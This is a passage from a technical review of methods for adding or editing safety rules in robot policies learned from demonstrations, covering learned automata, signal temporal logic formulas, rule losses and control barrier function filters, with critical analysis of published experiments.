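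The obstacle rule comes only partly from the detour. Araki and colleagues also build in the expectation that obstacles lead to the trap, that nothing leaves the trap, and that the trap has a negative reward. They make the reward depend only on the automaton state, so rules can no longer be hidden in the rewards of individual squares, as they could in 2019. Both changes should make edits more dependable, though part of the safety rule now comes from the designers.

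They tested the new version on 1,800 layouts for each of three tasks, with the goals, rules and movement unchanged. It succeeded on 100% of the driving layouts, compared with 58.6% for an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a common type of neural network for sequences. It succeeded on 99.9% of the lunchbox layouts, compared with 82.4% for the LSTM, and on 100% compared with 89.6% in a third task, opening a cabinet that may be locked. LVIN also needed far fewer examples than the LSTM, with 500 for driving compared with 6,000.

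The driving comparison is weak evidence about performance on new layouts, because the LSTM failed to learn the task even on its training layouts, where it scored only 58.5%. A simpler two-goal grid in *Additional Investigations of Deep Bayesian Nonparametric Learning of Rules and Plans* (Araki, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2020) provides better evidence. The LSTM fell from 88.8% on training layouts to 64% on new ones, apparently because it handled randomly placed obstacles poorly, while LVIN stayed above 99%. LVIN did have a head start, since it was given a model of how moves work and a prior that obstacles are bad.

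The cabinet task also includes this work's closest equivalent to adding a prohibition. Normally the robot checks whether the cabinet is locked and fetches the key only if it needs to. For an owner who already knows the cabinet is locked, Araki and colleagues edited the table so that checking it before fetching the key led to the trap. They redirected a few other entries to keep the rest of the job working. The real arm followed the new order and succeeded in 17 of 20 trials. Across all six original and edited tasks, it succeeded in 115 of 120 trials, and Araki and colleagues attribute every failure to mechanical trouble such as a dropped key.

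The experiments used small grids of at most 196 squares, each with at most one proposition, and the agent always knew exactly where it was and what was there. Even so, training on a desktop computer with one graphics card took 14 hours for driving and 180 hours for the task with four keys. Editing the automaton avoids retraining, but the planner must still update every square in every automaton state, and Araki and colleagues acknowledge that this computation scales poorly. They leave continuous spaces, in which a real car moves, to future work.

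### The car that needed a green light

The table that scored 100% on driving contained a mistake. In the correct automaton, a red light leads to a waiting state, and a green light leads back to ordinary driving. In the learned one, a red light leads to a copy of the ordinary driving state with a lower reward, and the car can reach the goal state only after encountering a green light. The car waits at red lights only because it needs the green light to finish.

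The automaton ran red lights because every training route passed a green light before reaching the goal. The learner therefore treated the green light as a goal to reach first. Tests on 1,800 layouts didn't expose the problem because those layouts had the same feature. Araki and colleagues found it by comparing the learned table with the true one, and they describe the learned table as less tidy but still interpretable.

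The paper does not report a test on a road without traffic lights, but the table implies that no sequence of moves there would lead to the goal state. The goal would then have no value on the car's map, and nothing would direct the planner to it, even from the next square. A road with two sets of lights could be more dangerous. Passing the first green light would meet the requirement for reaching the goal, so that requirement would no longer make the car stop at a later red light. Whether it stopped would depend on another entry in the table, which the demonstrations may never have tested.

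The obvious repair, deleting the goal's green-light requirement, would probably make things worse. The car could then finish on a road without lights, but the requirement was also what made it wait at red ones. The owner would also have to add a waiting state, with a transition to the trap for leaving before the light turns green. This too is an inference from the table, since Araki and colleagues did not try the edit. Their 2021 article repeats the red-light repair with the figures from 2019, but on a table that has a separate red-light state. The table learned without labels has no such state, so an owner could not change the same two numbers there.

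A similar problem affected the task with keys and doors. The intended rule was that each door is off limits until the agent has its key. Without state labels, the learner found a fixed sequence of Key A, Door A, Key D, Door D, and so on. The two are equivalent in the training layout, and the agent succeeded in every test. The fixed sequence would presumably fail in a building that required a different order. Readers get some warning from the displayed table, where entries with little evidence behind them appear nearly blank.

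### Automata from camera images

Recent work has focused on removing the need for hand-chosen propositions. In *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies*, Pan, Luo and colleagues (2026) learn an automaton from camera images and the position of a robot arm. A neural network converts each observation into a list of features, and a clustering algorithm groups similar observations into symbols, which replace propositions. A second network summarises what has happened so far, and histories with similar summaries become one automaton state. Each arrow in the automaton stores the average movement the demonstrators made at that point. The robot's movement is this average plus a correction from a third network, which takes the current image as input.

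With about 25 demonstrations per task, the system scored 88% at stacking Lego bricks with a real robot arm, 94% at sorting cans by colour and 94% at moving a clothes hanger past an obstacle. A general-purpose robot model with about 150 times as many parameters scored 59%, 76% and 65% after fine-tuning. The percentages are consistent with 17 trials per task, which would make them rough, but the gap is large. The automaton also lets the robot recover from some errors, for instance by repeating the alignment step until the brick is in position.

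Pan and colleagues do not report testing an edited automaton, and their design gives some reason to doubt that a simple edit would change the robot's behaviour. Where the Lego task branches, the correction network determines which branch the robot takes, and the automaton follows. If an owner deleted one branch, the network might keep steering the arm towards it, much as the lunchbox control kept packing in the old order. The owner would also need a symbol for the forbidden event, but the clusters come from demonstrations in which that event may never have occurred.

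Zhan, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *LATMOS*, criticise the methods of Araki and colleagues for relying on handcrafted symbols. Their own model learns from images and video and represents the stage of a task as a list of continuous numbers, which makes it more tolerant of errors. When they added modest noise to the propositions in the training data, the best version of their model still classified 79% of test sequences correctly. Two traditional methods for learning automata scored zero, including spectral learning, which the 2020 version of LVIN used for its first guess. But the list of numbers has no entry for "red light" that an owner could set to 1. They test whether the model can check and plan tasks, but do not test edits. They hope to link its internal states to language later, so that a language model could interpret them.

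In *Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation*, Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2024) also learn an automaton from visual demonstrations without predefined propositions. They use it as a reward for training a policy, so editing the automaton would presumably change the robot's behaviour only after more training.

The camera-based work closest to editing is *See and Switch* (2026), which represents a robot's task as a graph of skills. At each decision point, the robot uses a camera on its hand to choose the next skill, so it can, for example, notice a closed door before colliding with it. When none of the known skills fits what the camera shows, the user demonstrates a new one and the system adds it as a branch. This lets someone with no programming experience extend the robot's task after training. However, *See and Switch* leaves existing branches unchanged, whereas a safety rule has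 to remove behaviour.

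## A learned driving formula given a lower speed limit

Liu and colleagues used recorded runs to train a simulated car to approach an unmarked crosswalk in fog. Another car, ahead in the next lane, blocks its view of anyone crossing. The other driver brakes for pedestrians, so the first car has to watch the other car and stop when it slows down. The training method also produced a formula for the task in signal temporal logic. Liu and colleagues added a speed limit to this formula and later lowered it.

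This method handles continuous speeds and learns its own thresholds and time windows, unlike the grid-based driving automaton of Araki and colleagues. However, an edit takes effect only after the policy is retrained.

### Learning from the policy's own failures

The method uses two neural networks. The inference network encodes a formula. Given a run, it outputs the formula's robustness, positive for success and negative for failure. Each run xᵢ in the data has a label lᵢ, which is 1 for an expert run and −1 for a bad one. The aim is to misclassify as few runs as possible. A count of mistakes gives a training algorithm no gradient to follow, so Liu and colleagues minimise this instead:

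(1/N) Σ max(0, ε − lᵢ r(xᵢ)) + β₁ × complexity − β₂ ε

Here N is the number of runs, r(xᵢ) is the robustness of run i, and ε is a margin that training also adjusts. A run has zero loss if it falls on the correct side of the formula by at least ε. With ε at 0.2, an expert run with a robustness of 0.5 has zero loss, while a bad run with a robustness of 0.1 has a loss of 0.3. The β₁ term penalises complicated formulas, and the β₂ term rewards a wide gap between good and bad runs.

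The policy network chooses the car's acceleration. It is a recurrent network, meaning that it keeps a memory of earlier states. Its training maximises the average robustness of M simulated runs:

(1/M) Σ r(xⱼ)

Each simulated run combines a random starting state for the controlled car with a recording of the other car. The model of the controlled car's motion is known and differentiable, so the training algorithm can calculate how the policy's weights affect the score through every time step.

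The two networks train in turn. After each round, the policy's runs are added to the data with the label −1, and the inference network looks for a formula that separates them from the expert runs. The idea comes from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fakes and another learns to detect them. Training stops when the inference network can no longer separate the two kinds of run.

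A simplified example shows why this tightens the formula. Suppose the experts never exceed a speed of 5 and the recorded bad runs all reach 12. Any limit between 5 and 12 classifies the data perfectly, and 8.5 gives the widest margin. If the policy then produces a run that reaches 8, that run gets a bad label, and the limit with the widest margin drops to 6.5.

The crosswalk policy also developed a fault that was missing from the original data. The recorded bad runs showed only a car that stopped when nobody was crossing or failed to slow down for a pedestrian. After the first round, the policy drove so fast that it stopped a long way in front of the other car. The final formula has a clause that limits the car's speed in the middle of the run.

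The method treats every run the policy produces as bad, including good ones, so in later rounds the formula may start to exclude acceptable driving just because it differs from the experts'.

### The learned formula

The data came from Carla, a driving simulator. It consisted of 800 runs, with 200 good and 200 bad ones for each situation, pedestrian or no pedestrian. After three rounds of training, the formula was:

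(G[45,47] w > 2.35 ∧ G[20,57] v > 1.31 ∧ G[24,46] v < 5.55)

∨ (F[42,55] w < 2.94 ∧ F[20,57] v < 0.01 ∧ G[24,46] v < 5.55)

Here v is the learning car's speed and w is the other car's speed. The square brackets give time steps, and ∨ means "or". If the other car stays above 2.35 during steps 45 to 47, the learning car must stay above 1.31 from step 20 to the end. If the other car drops below 2.94 at some point during steps 42 to 55, the learning car must come to a full stop at some point. In both cases, the learning car must stay below 5.55 during steps 24 to 46.

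The formula contains "or", but Liu and colleagues can read it as "if" because the other car met exactly one of the two conditions in every recorded run. If the other car cruised at 2.5, it would meet both conditions, and the learning car could satisfy the formula by either stopping or driving on.

The formula also does not specify where the car should stop. A car that paused at step 20 and then drove over the crosswalk in front of a pedestrian would satisfy it. The trained car stopped in front of the pedestrian in Carla, but the formula alone does not explain why it stopped there.

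### From a limit of 10 to a limit of 4

The added speed rule was:

G[0,57] (v ≤ 10 ∧ v > −1)

Liu and colleagues joined a speed limit of 10 to the learned formula with "and" inside the inference network, so the policy trained on both. They present the limit as an example of a critical rule that the experts already obey. They then imagined roadworks that reduce the limit to 4 and retrained the policy with that limit. This is a harder test because the expert runs break the new limit, so a policy that copied them would too. Liu and colleagues report that the retrained policy obeyed both the new limit and the learned formula.

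The evidence for this is a plot of sampled runs on the same road, with no violation rate. The plot shows position over time, so readers have to judge speed from the slope of a curve and could easily miss a brief violation. Even 20 runs with no violations would be compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 14%.

Liu and colleagues also don't report, as a baseline, how often the old policy would have broken the new limit. The old policy may have obeyed it for part of the run. When nobody is crossing, the old formula requires a speed between 1.31 and 5.55 during steps 24 to 46. The speed farthest from both bounds is the midpoint, 3.43, which is already below the new limit of 4.

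Under the new limit of 4, the speed with the most room is 2.655, 1.345 below the limit. A policy close to this optimum would drive more slowly than the rules require, but it would have a useful buffer against tracking errors. The policy trained on a very simple model, in which each step adds the speed to the position and the acceleration to the speed. Carla's cars are more complicated, so one of the simulator's own controllers had to track the policy's output. If that controller overshot by 0.5, a car aiming for 3.9 would break the limit, but one aiming for 2.655 would not. The Carla run that Liu and colleagues describe used the policy trained under the limit of 10.

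This test changed only the rule and reused the same recordings of the other car, which therefore still broke the new limit. Real roadworks would slow the other driver too. If that driver slowed to a speed of 2 with nobody crossing, the formula would treat this as braking for a pedestrian and require the learning car to stop. The owner would then have to edit the thresholds for the other car as well as the speed limit.

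Maximising robustness can also reward the car for reversing. With a pedestrian on the crosswalk, the clause "at some point v < 0.01" has a margin of just 0.01 when the car stands still. Rolling backwards raises that margin but reduces the margin for the ban on speeds below −1. The exact optimum is a speed of −0.495, where both margins are 0.505. Training may never reach that optimum, but the objective's author surely did not intend to reward reversing.

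### The obstacle that the formula left out

In the other experiment by Liu and colleagues, a wheeled robot had to visit region A or region B and then region C, always avoiding an obstacle. The data consisted of 300 expert runs and no bad ones, so the first bad runs came from a policy with random weights. The inference network received the robot's distance from each region and from the obstacle. After four rounds it had learned:

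(F[2,14] d_A < 1.5 ∨ F[4,12] d_B < 0.86) ∧ F[12,20] d_C < 0.69

Each d is the distance to the centre of a region. The formula includes the visits but not the obstacle. Liu and colleagues explain that the shorter formula was enough to classify the data and that their method favours simple formulas.

A clause enters the formula only if it corrects mistakes. Suppose that every bad run fails to reach region C in time. The clause about C then rejects all of them, and a clause about the obstacle would add complexity without fixing any errors. The obstacle clause would help only if the data contained a run that made all the right visits but also hit the obstacle. The policy has to produce such a run, so if its usual route misses the obstacle, the formula will not include the obstacle rule.

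The trained robot completed the task and tended to go through region B from every starting position. But if the owner moved the obstacle onto that route and retrained the policy on the same formula, the objective would not keep the robot away from the obstacle.

All the expert runs kept clear of the obstacle, so they contained evidence for the missing rule, whereas the gaps in Araki and colleagues' table concerned events that the demonstrations never contained. The scoring method of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues would probably have used the evidence in the expert runs, because it favours rules that random runs often break. An owner can add the missing clause by hand, as Liu and colleagues added the speed limit, but first has to notice that it is missing.

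An older approach avoids the problem by having the user write the safety rules. In *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* by Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2021), the user writes formulas for "hard" requirements, such as always avoiding obstacles, and "soft" ones, such as reaching the goal quickly. The method uses these formulas to rank the demonstrations and turn them into rewards, with more weight on the hard requirements. A training episode ends as soon as the robot breaks a hard requirement. On a 5 by 5 grid, the method recovered a reasonable reward from two good demonstrations and one bad one, while a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning needed at least 60 optimal ones. Because the user writes the safety rule, it cannot drop out of the objective, but the user has to know it in advance. Puranic and colleagues test the resulting policies by experiment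 but do not prove them safe.

### A limit that cannot be met

The learned formula was compatible with the speed limit of 4. A limit of 1, which Liu and colleagues did not test, would conflict with the formula when nobody is crossing, because the formula then requires a speed above 1.31 from step 20 onwards.

The margins are v − 1.31 for the minimum speed and 1 − v for the limit. The robustness of the whole formula cannot exceed the smaller margin, which is largest when the two are equal:

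v − 1.31 = 1 − v, so v = 1.155

At this speed, the car exceeds the new limit by 0.155 and falls short of the old minimum by the same amount, so both margins are −0.155. Driving at exactly 1 would obey the limit but score −0.31, so training pushes the policy away from the legal speed. The other half of the formula doesn't raise the score if the other car continues at 5, because it requires that car to slow to below 2.94, and 5 is 2.06 too fast.

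Training still finishes and returns a policy. The only warning is a negative score, and averaging can hide even that if the runs that include a pedestrian have high scores.

The compromise also depends on units. If the other speeds are in metres per second but the owner writes the new limit in kilometres per hour, the limit's margin counts 3.6 times as much, and the best speed drops from 1.155 to about 1.067 metres per second. The choice of units therefore acts as a weight, even though robustness has no explicit weights. Ranking the rules, as Halder and colleagues do, would avoid this. With the speed limit ranked first, the car would drive at 1 metre per second and break only the minimum speed rule.

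### Checking for conflicts and restricting actions

Software can detect such a conflict before anyone trains a policy. *Diagnosis and Repair for Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Ghosh, Sadigh and colleagues, 2016) describes a method that translates the formula and the model of the car's motion into linear constraints, some of which involve yes-or-no variables. A standard solver then looks for a run that satisfies them all. If there is none, the solver isolates a set of constraints that cannot hold together, and the method traces these back to clauses in the formula and suggests new numbers for those clauses.

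One of their examples shows that clauses can conflict even when each looks reasonable. Two cars start from rest, each 1 metre from the centre of an intersection. The other car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared. The controlled car must always accelerate at 1.5 to 2.5 metres per second squared, and the cars must never both be within half a metre of the centre. After one second, the other car is exactly at the centre and the controlled car is at most 0.25 metres from it, whichever allowed acceleration it uses.

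For the limit of 1, this kind of check should identify the two speed clauses as the conflict. Raising the limit or lowering the minimum would resolve it, so the owner should specify which numbers the software may change. Otherwise the software might repair the formula by relaxing the safety rule.

Even if a good run exists, the policy may not find it. *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why training on robustness cannot guarantee that a policy satisfies its formula. Training may settle on a local optimum, and a policy that succeeds in training may fail from a new starting point or in a new environment.

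Their remedy restricts the policy's actions with control barrier functions. Each function measures how far the system is from breaking a rule, and a constraint limits how quickly that distance can shrink. For a speed limit of 4, the distance is 4 − v, where v is the car's speed. The simplest constraint is that acceleration must not exceed p(4 − v), where p is a positive number. If p is 0.4, a car travelling at 3.5 can accelerate by at most 0.2, and a car travelling at 4 cannot accelerate at all. The neural network outputs an action, and an optimiser finds a suitable action that satisfies the constraint.

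Some of the same researchers had used barrier functions before the crosswalk experiment. *Recurrent Neural Network Controllers for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Liu, Mehdipour and Belta, 2020) used them to guarantee the safety of a recurrent policy. *Safe Model-based Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (Liu, Nishioka and Belta, 2021) also learned the model of the system's motion from data, and claimed only that barrier functions improved safety. The weaker claim is sensible because a constraint calculated from a wrong model can allow an unsafe action. The crosswalk policy had no such constraint, and only its training score encouraged it to obey the speed limit.

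A hard constraint can be impossible to satisfy. If the car is travelling at 6 when the limit of 4 takes effect, the constraint above requires it to brake at 0.8 or more. If the brakes can only reach 0.5, the optimiser has no action to return. The 2025 method therefore includes feasibility in the training score and uses neural networks to adjust numbers such as p during the run. It accepts only a restricted set of formulas, without "or", "until" or nested time operators. The crosswalk formula contains an "or", so the method could enforce the speed limit but not the whole formula.

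### Violation rates in later work

In *ILCL*, Cho, Jang and Park (2025) set up a similar contest between a formula and a policy, and they do report violation rates. A genetic algorithm generates formulas by swapping and mutating their parts. It looks for a formula that is satisfied by every expert run and violated by as many of the earlier policies' runs as possible. The policy must maximise a separate task reward without violating the formula.

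In one task, an agent had to reach a goal, always avoid red regions, and avoid blue regions until it had reached a green one. The method learned from 20 demonstrations, and the example formula that Cho and colleagues print includes the ban on red, with a minimum distance of 0.205 instead of the true 0.2. This safety rule survived even though their method also penalises large formulas, and the separate reward may be the reason. A policy rewarded for reaching the goal quickly will cut through red regions until a clause forbids it, so training produces the failures that were apparently missing from the experiment with the wheeled robot.

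Cho and colleagues then trained new policies under the learned formulas in new environments. In the hardest task, a gripper had to push a peg into a shallow hole while the peg stayed in contact with both. The hole tilted by at most 10 degrees in the demonstrations and by 45 or 90 degrees in the tests. The policies broke the true rule in 63.3% of test runs. Most of the competing methods had violation rates above 85.9% across the tasks. A run counts as a violation if it breaks the rule at even one time step, and the violations were small on average.

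Most of these failures probably came from the policy rather than the formula. In Cho and colleagues' example for the peg task, only 11.2% of the runs that obeyed the learned formula violated the true rule. The average across four tasks, with one example formula each, was 7.8%. They partly blame the training method for the policy's failures, because it penalizes violations by an adjustable amount, which a high enough task reward can outweigh.

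In *Diverse Controllable Diffusion Policy with Signal Temporal Logic*, Meng and Fan (2025) trained a driving policy that takes the speed limit as an input. In a roundabout scene, the car waited for all other traffic when the limit was 1 metre per second and joined the queue when it was 4 or 6. In 26 simulated trials, 76.3% of the trajectories the policy generated satisfied all the rules. Those trials used the widest range of settings found in the training data, so the figure does not measure how often the car obeys a newly lowered limit.

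*Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (Dagda, Asodia and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match to the roadworks example, in which the experts themselves break the rule. Dagda and colleagues first trained a neural network to copy a simulated driver, then trained it further with rewards for obeying selected rules from the UK's Highway Code. After the copying stage, the network produced a legal speed on icy roads in only 43.6% of cases, which they attribute to demonstrations that broke the rule. The further training raised this to 100%. Across all the rules, the best version increased the pass rate from 92.9% to 97.6%, although compliance with the safe following distance rule improved by only a few percentage points.

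These figures come from about 3,600 recorded images, for which software projected the effect of each proposed action a short way ahead. The car's earlier actions therefore never affected the situations it faced later. The same rule checker produced both the training rewards and the test results, so the tests would not reveal a mistake in the checker. The icy-road result may contain such a mistake, because the simulated driving took place in clear and rainy weather, and a separate vision model classified which roads were icy.

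In *TrafficSignBench*, Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an existing planner on runs by other planners that had explicit traffic-sign constraints. They then let it drive on maps that it had not seen in training. In the scenarios with speed signs, the share of runs that obeyed the sign and reached the destination rose from 29.8% to 96.2%. Across all 29 types of scenario, 3.4% of runs broke the rule on the sign. When the researchers hid the identity of the signs from the planner, compliance in a sample of the speed scenarios fell from 98.8% to 18.8%, so its behaviour clearly depended on knowing which sign it faced. The planner received each sign as data and did not have to recognise it in an image. Each scenario was built mainly around one sign, so these rates are weak evidence of how the planner would handle a speed limit that conflicts with another rule.

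## Adding a rule when the objective cannot be read

In *Elaborating on Learned Demonstrations with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2020) add rules to a demonstrated movement without turning the rest of the task into a formula. In one example, a person uses virtual-reality controllers to guide a PR-2, a two-armed research robot, as it pours rubber ducks from a cup into a container. The person often tips the cup too early because its tilt is hard to judge from a distance. The added rule is that the robot must not tip the cup until the cup is close to the container. The rest of the task is specified only by the recorded demonstrations, which don't state an objective that a person can read. If this works, adding a safety rule may not require a readable objective.

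### A rule in the training loss

In this method, a neural network takes in the positions of the gripper and nearby objects. It outputs the weights of a "dynamic movement primitive", an equation that pulls the arm smoothly towards a goal while the weights bend its path. Training minimises:

imitation loss + η × rule loss

The imitation loss is the average squared distance between the arm's position and the demonstrated position at the same moment. η sets the weight of the rule relative to imitation and is 1 in the simulated experiments.

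The rule loss measures how badly the movement breaks a temporal-logic formula. Under the rule "speed at most 4", a speed of 5 has a loss of 1, while speeds of 4 and 3 have a loss of 0. The parts of a formula combine as they do for robustness, but with maximum and minimum swapped, because a larger loss means a worse violation. Smooth approximations again replace the maximum and minimum.

Robustness keeps rising as the margin grows, but this loss stops falling at zero. Unlike the crosswalk formula, it would not reward a car for rolling backwards, but it also would not reward the car for keeping a buffer against errors.

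Apart from the smoothing, a rule loss of zero proves that the movement obeys the rule for that input. But training minimises the sum of the two losses, so it may leave a rule partly broken if obeying it would take the arm too far from the demonstration. Innes and Ramamoorthy tested this on simulated curves in a square 1 unit wide. For single demonstrations, training cut the loss for avoiding an object from 0.0695 to 0.0003, but the loss for a speed limit only from 0.0098 to 0.0090. The imitation loss may be the cause, because an arm that slows down falls behind the demonstration. The learned path mostly reduced its speed by cutting a corner.

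### Searching for inputs that break the rule

To make the rule hold in new layouts, Innes and Ramamoorthy search for counterexamples during training. The search starts at a random point within 0.01 of a training input in each coordinate. It then takes ten gradient steps toward inputs for which the movement breaks the rule or comes closer to breaking it, moving the input back into range whenever it leaves. The network trains on the result. Ten steps can miss a counterexample, so failing to find one doesn't prove that the rule holds throughout the range. The range is also small, since an object can move by only 1% of the scene's width in each direction.

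They trained on 100 demonstrations for each rule and measured the average rule loss on 20 new inputs:

| Rule | No rule in training | Rule, no search | Rule and search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid an object | 0.0605 | 0.0272 | 0.0192 |
| Visit two objects | 0.1390 | 0.0413 | 0.0369 |
| Stay within a band | 0.0286 | 0.0022 | 0.0002 |
| Obey a speed limit | 0.0089 | 0.0070 | 0.0069 |

The search helped most with the band. Innes and Ramamoorthy suggest this is because few training curves left the band, so without the search there was little to learn from.

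The paper does not report violation rates, but the definitions allow a rough estimate if we ignore the smoothing. The avoidance rule requires a squared distance of at least 0.1 from the object, so a path's loss is at most 0.1, even if it passes through the object's centre. An average loss of 0.0192 over 20 inputs means that at least four paths broke the rule, compared with at least 13 without the rule in training. The speed limit was 0.015, so an average loss of 0.0069 means that the arm's top speed was about 46% over the limit on average. Training with the rules improved compliance, but not enough to call the policies safe.

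On the PR-2, the rule loss for pouring fell from 0.0833 to 0.0038. In a second task, the robot had to reach a red cube, and the added rules required it to avoid a purple bowl and visit a green cube on the way. The rule loss for this task fell from 0.1143 to 0.0104. The imitation loss rose about ninefold for pouring and twelvefold for reaching. Innes and Ramamoorthy do not report how many ducks spilled or how many movements came too close to the bowl.

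The pouring rule allows tipping close to the container. Unexpectedly, the robot obeyed the rule mainly by bringing the cup there earlier, rather than by holding it level for longer. This shows the main advantage of putting a rule into training, which is that the whole movement can change to suit it.

The printed pouring formula has a misplaced bracket, so "always" applies only to the distance condition. Any movement that ever reaches the container therefore satisfies the formula as printed. The training must have used the intended version, because the original movement had a positive loss.

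### Stopping at a wall

A safety filter leaves the policy alone and checks each action just before the robot carries it out. Many filters use control barrier functions, which also restricted the car's acceleration in the work on BarrierNet. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, start from a function h that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. In its simplest form, the condition on an action is:

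ḣ ≥ −αh

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes under that action, and α is a positive number called the barrier rate. Among the actions u that meet this condition, the filter picks the one closest to the policy's requested action, by minimising (u − requested u)².

Suppose a wall stands at position 10, a robot is at 9, and the robot's control is its speed u. The distance to the wall is h = 1, and it shrinks at rate u, so ḣ = −u. With a barrier rate of 1, the condition is u ≤ 1. If the policy outputs a speed of 3, the filter cuts it to 1. At 9.5 the filter would cut it to 0.5, so the robot keeps approaching the wall but never touches it. The filter does not change a command to back away. With a barrier rate of 5, the filter would allow a speed of 3 until the robot reached 9.4.

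Ames and colleagues prove that, under some technical assumptions, a controller that always meets the condition stays in the safe set. If an error puts the robot at 10.2, the condition requires it to back out at a speed of at least 0.2.

The proof holds only if the model is accurate. If the wall is really at 9.8, the filter with a barrier rate of 1 lets the robot drive into it after about 1.6 seconds. The control must also affect ḣ directly. Speed does, but many robots control acceleration, which does not. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) points to extended barrier functions for such cases. A robot at 9 with a speed of 3 and maximum braking of 2 needs a distance of 2.25 to stop, so it will hit the wall whatever the filter does. The barrier has to account for braking distance much earlier. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear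 Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives tests for whether a filter will always have an allowed action under such limits, though only for linear systems.

### Learning the barrier from people

Writing h for a wall takes one subtraction. It is harder to write a rule for how close a robot holding a knife may come to someone's arm, partly because people differ in what they find comfortable.

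In *Safe Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Control Barrier Function*, Yang, Chen and Gombolay (2022) trained a neural network to act as h, with positive values for states from safe demonstrations and negative values for states close to obstacles. They added a penalty for breaking the barrier condition to the policy's training loss, much as Innes and Ramamoorthy added a rule loss, rather than using h as a filter. Collision rates fell from 58% to 49% for a simulated racing car with 8 moving obstacles, from 100% to 80% with 16, and from 61% to 31% for a drone with 32. Success rates barely changed. They attribute the remaining collisions to the trade-off between safety and reaching the goal, and suggest adding a shield as a next step.

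*Enhancing Safety in Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via Control Barrier Function Shielding* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes SECURE, a method that builds a control barrier function from human demonstrations and uses it to shield a learned policy. People show the robot "near-dangerous" states, for example by moving an arm close to the robot while it stands still. When the policy proposes a batch of actions, the shield predicts the result of each one and discards those that break the barrier condition. If too few remain, SECURE samples more widely. The robot carries out the average of the safe actions or, if the average is itself unsafe, the safe action nearest to it.

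| Task | Dangerous runs, no shield | Dangerous runs, SECURE | Success, no shield | Success, SECURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car among 16 moving cars | 75.4% | 4.2% | 46.8% | 49.2% |
| Pushing a tall block | 31.3% | 0% | 52.9% | 96.6% |
| Cutting food near a person | 100% | 0% | 80% | 90% |

The first two tasks were simulated. The cutting task used a real arm but only ten runs, so the result is compatible with a true danger rate of up to about 26%.

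The same study comes close to directly comparing filtering with changing the objective. In the car task, training the barrier and the policy together led to danger in 77.7% of runs, compared with 3.3% for the shield in that experiment. However, the authors consider the main difficulty to be that the barrier kept changing while the policy trained on it. A fixed barrier in the training loss might have done better.

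SECURE acknowledges that it has no absolute guarantee. In a test where the true barrier was known, the learned barrier labelled 4.1% of unsafe states as safe. SECURE also reports strong results with up to half the training labels wrong. The result at one half is hard to explain if the errors were random, because the labels would then contain no information.

In a study with twelve users, the robot placed a cup of coffee while the user reached for a book. When the policy had learned from everyone's demonstrations, users rated barriers trained on their own examples about as safe as barriers trained on everyone's (35.4 and 35.3 out of 42). When the policy had learned only from the user's own demonstrations, they rated the personal barriers lower (31.3 against 33.3). With so few users, the differences were not statistically significant. One user called a personal barrier "exactly how I defined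 my comfort zone". But the learned barrier is a neural network, so a user who wants the robot to keep 10 centimetres further away cannot make that change by editing a number.

### Filters on general-purpose robot policies

Since 2025, researchers have attached filters to vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents AEGIS, a filter that needs no retraining. A vision-language model identifies the most dangerous object in the scene, a detector locates it, and depth cameras measure it. The filter then encloses the object and the robot's gripper in ellipsoids and keeps the ellipsoids apart.

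In 1,600 simulated runs with added obstacles, AEGIS raised the share of collision-free runs from 17.1% to 68.9%. Task success also rose, from 57.8% to 67.5%, because the unfiltered robot often knocked things over and blocked its own way. But on the longest tasks, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%.

AEGIS comes with a proof that the gripper will not hit the obstacle, yet almost a third of runs had a collision. The proof assumes that the ellipsoids fully enclose the obstacle and the gripper. But the system sometimes picked the wrong object as the obstacle, misjudged the obstacle's position or underestimated its size, and nothing protected the rest of the arm.

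*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) extended the filter to the wrist and forearm and made it track moving objects. In simulation, the share of runs with a collision fell from 65.6% to 27.3%, and the share that finished the task without one rose from 29.4% to 50.4%. A real arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. When no allowed action exists, the optimisation has no solution and the system carries out the policy's original action unfiltered. Agarwal and Raghunathan therefore claim no guarantee for the deployed system.

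A filter can also enforce rules that are hard to express as distances. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), a barrier learned from camera images guided a robot to lift an open bag without spilling its contents, with an 80% success rate.

### Safe but stuck

Suppose the robot at the wall has to reach a point directly on the other side, and there is a door a little to the left. The policy keeps outputting "forward", the filter keeps reducing the speed, and the robot never looks for the door.

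*Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that such unwanted resting points always lie on the edge of the safe set, and that changing the barrier rate does not remove them. The results imply that at least one such point exists for a robot moving in a plane around a bounded obstacle. The point may be unstable, so that a slight nudge sends the robot around the obstacle. With some obstacle shapes, however, the robot gets stuck whichever original controller the designer chooses.

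A safety filter can also push a learned policy into states that its demonstrations never covered. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) tested a barrier filter on three simulated tasks with a moving object nearby. Average task success was 4%, compared with 70% for their own control system with its safety checks off. Their alternative brakes along the path the policy already planned, and it succeeded in 69% to 72% of runs, depending on the safety rule. In a real sorting task next to a person, braking succeeded in 80% of runs and the barrier filter in 43%. Braking works well when the person will soon move away, but the robot would wait forever in front of a fixed obstacle, a case that Römer and colleagues leave to future work.

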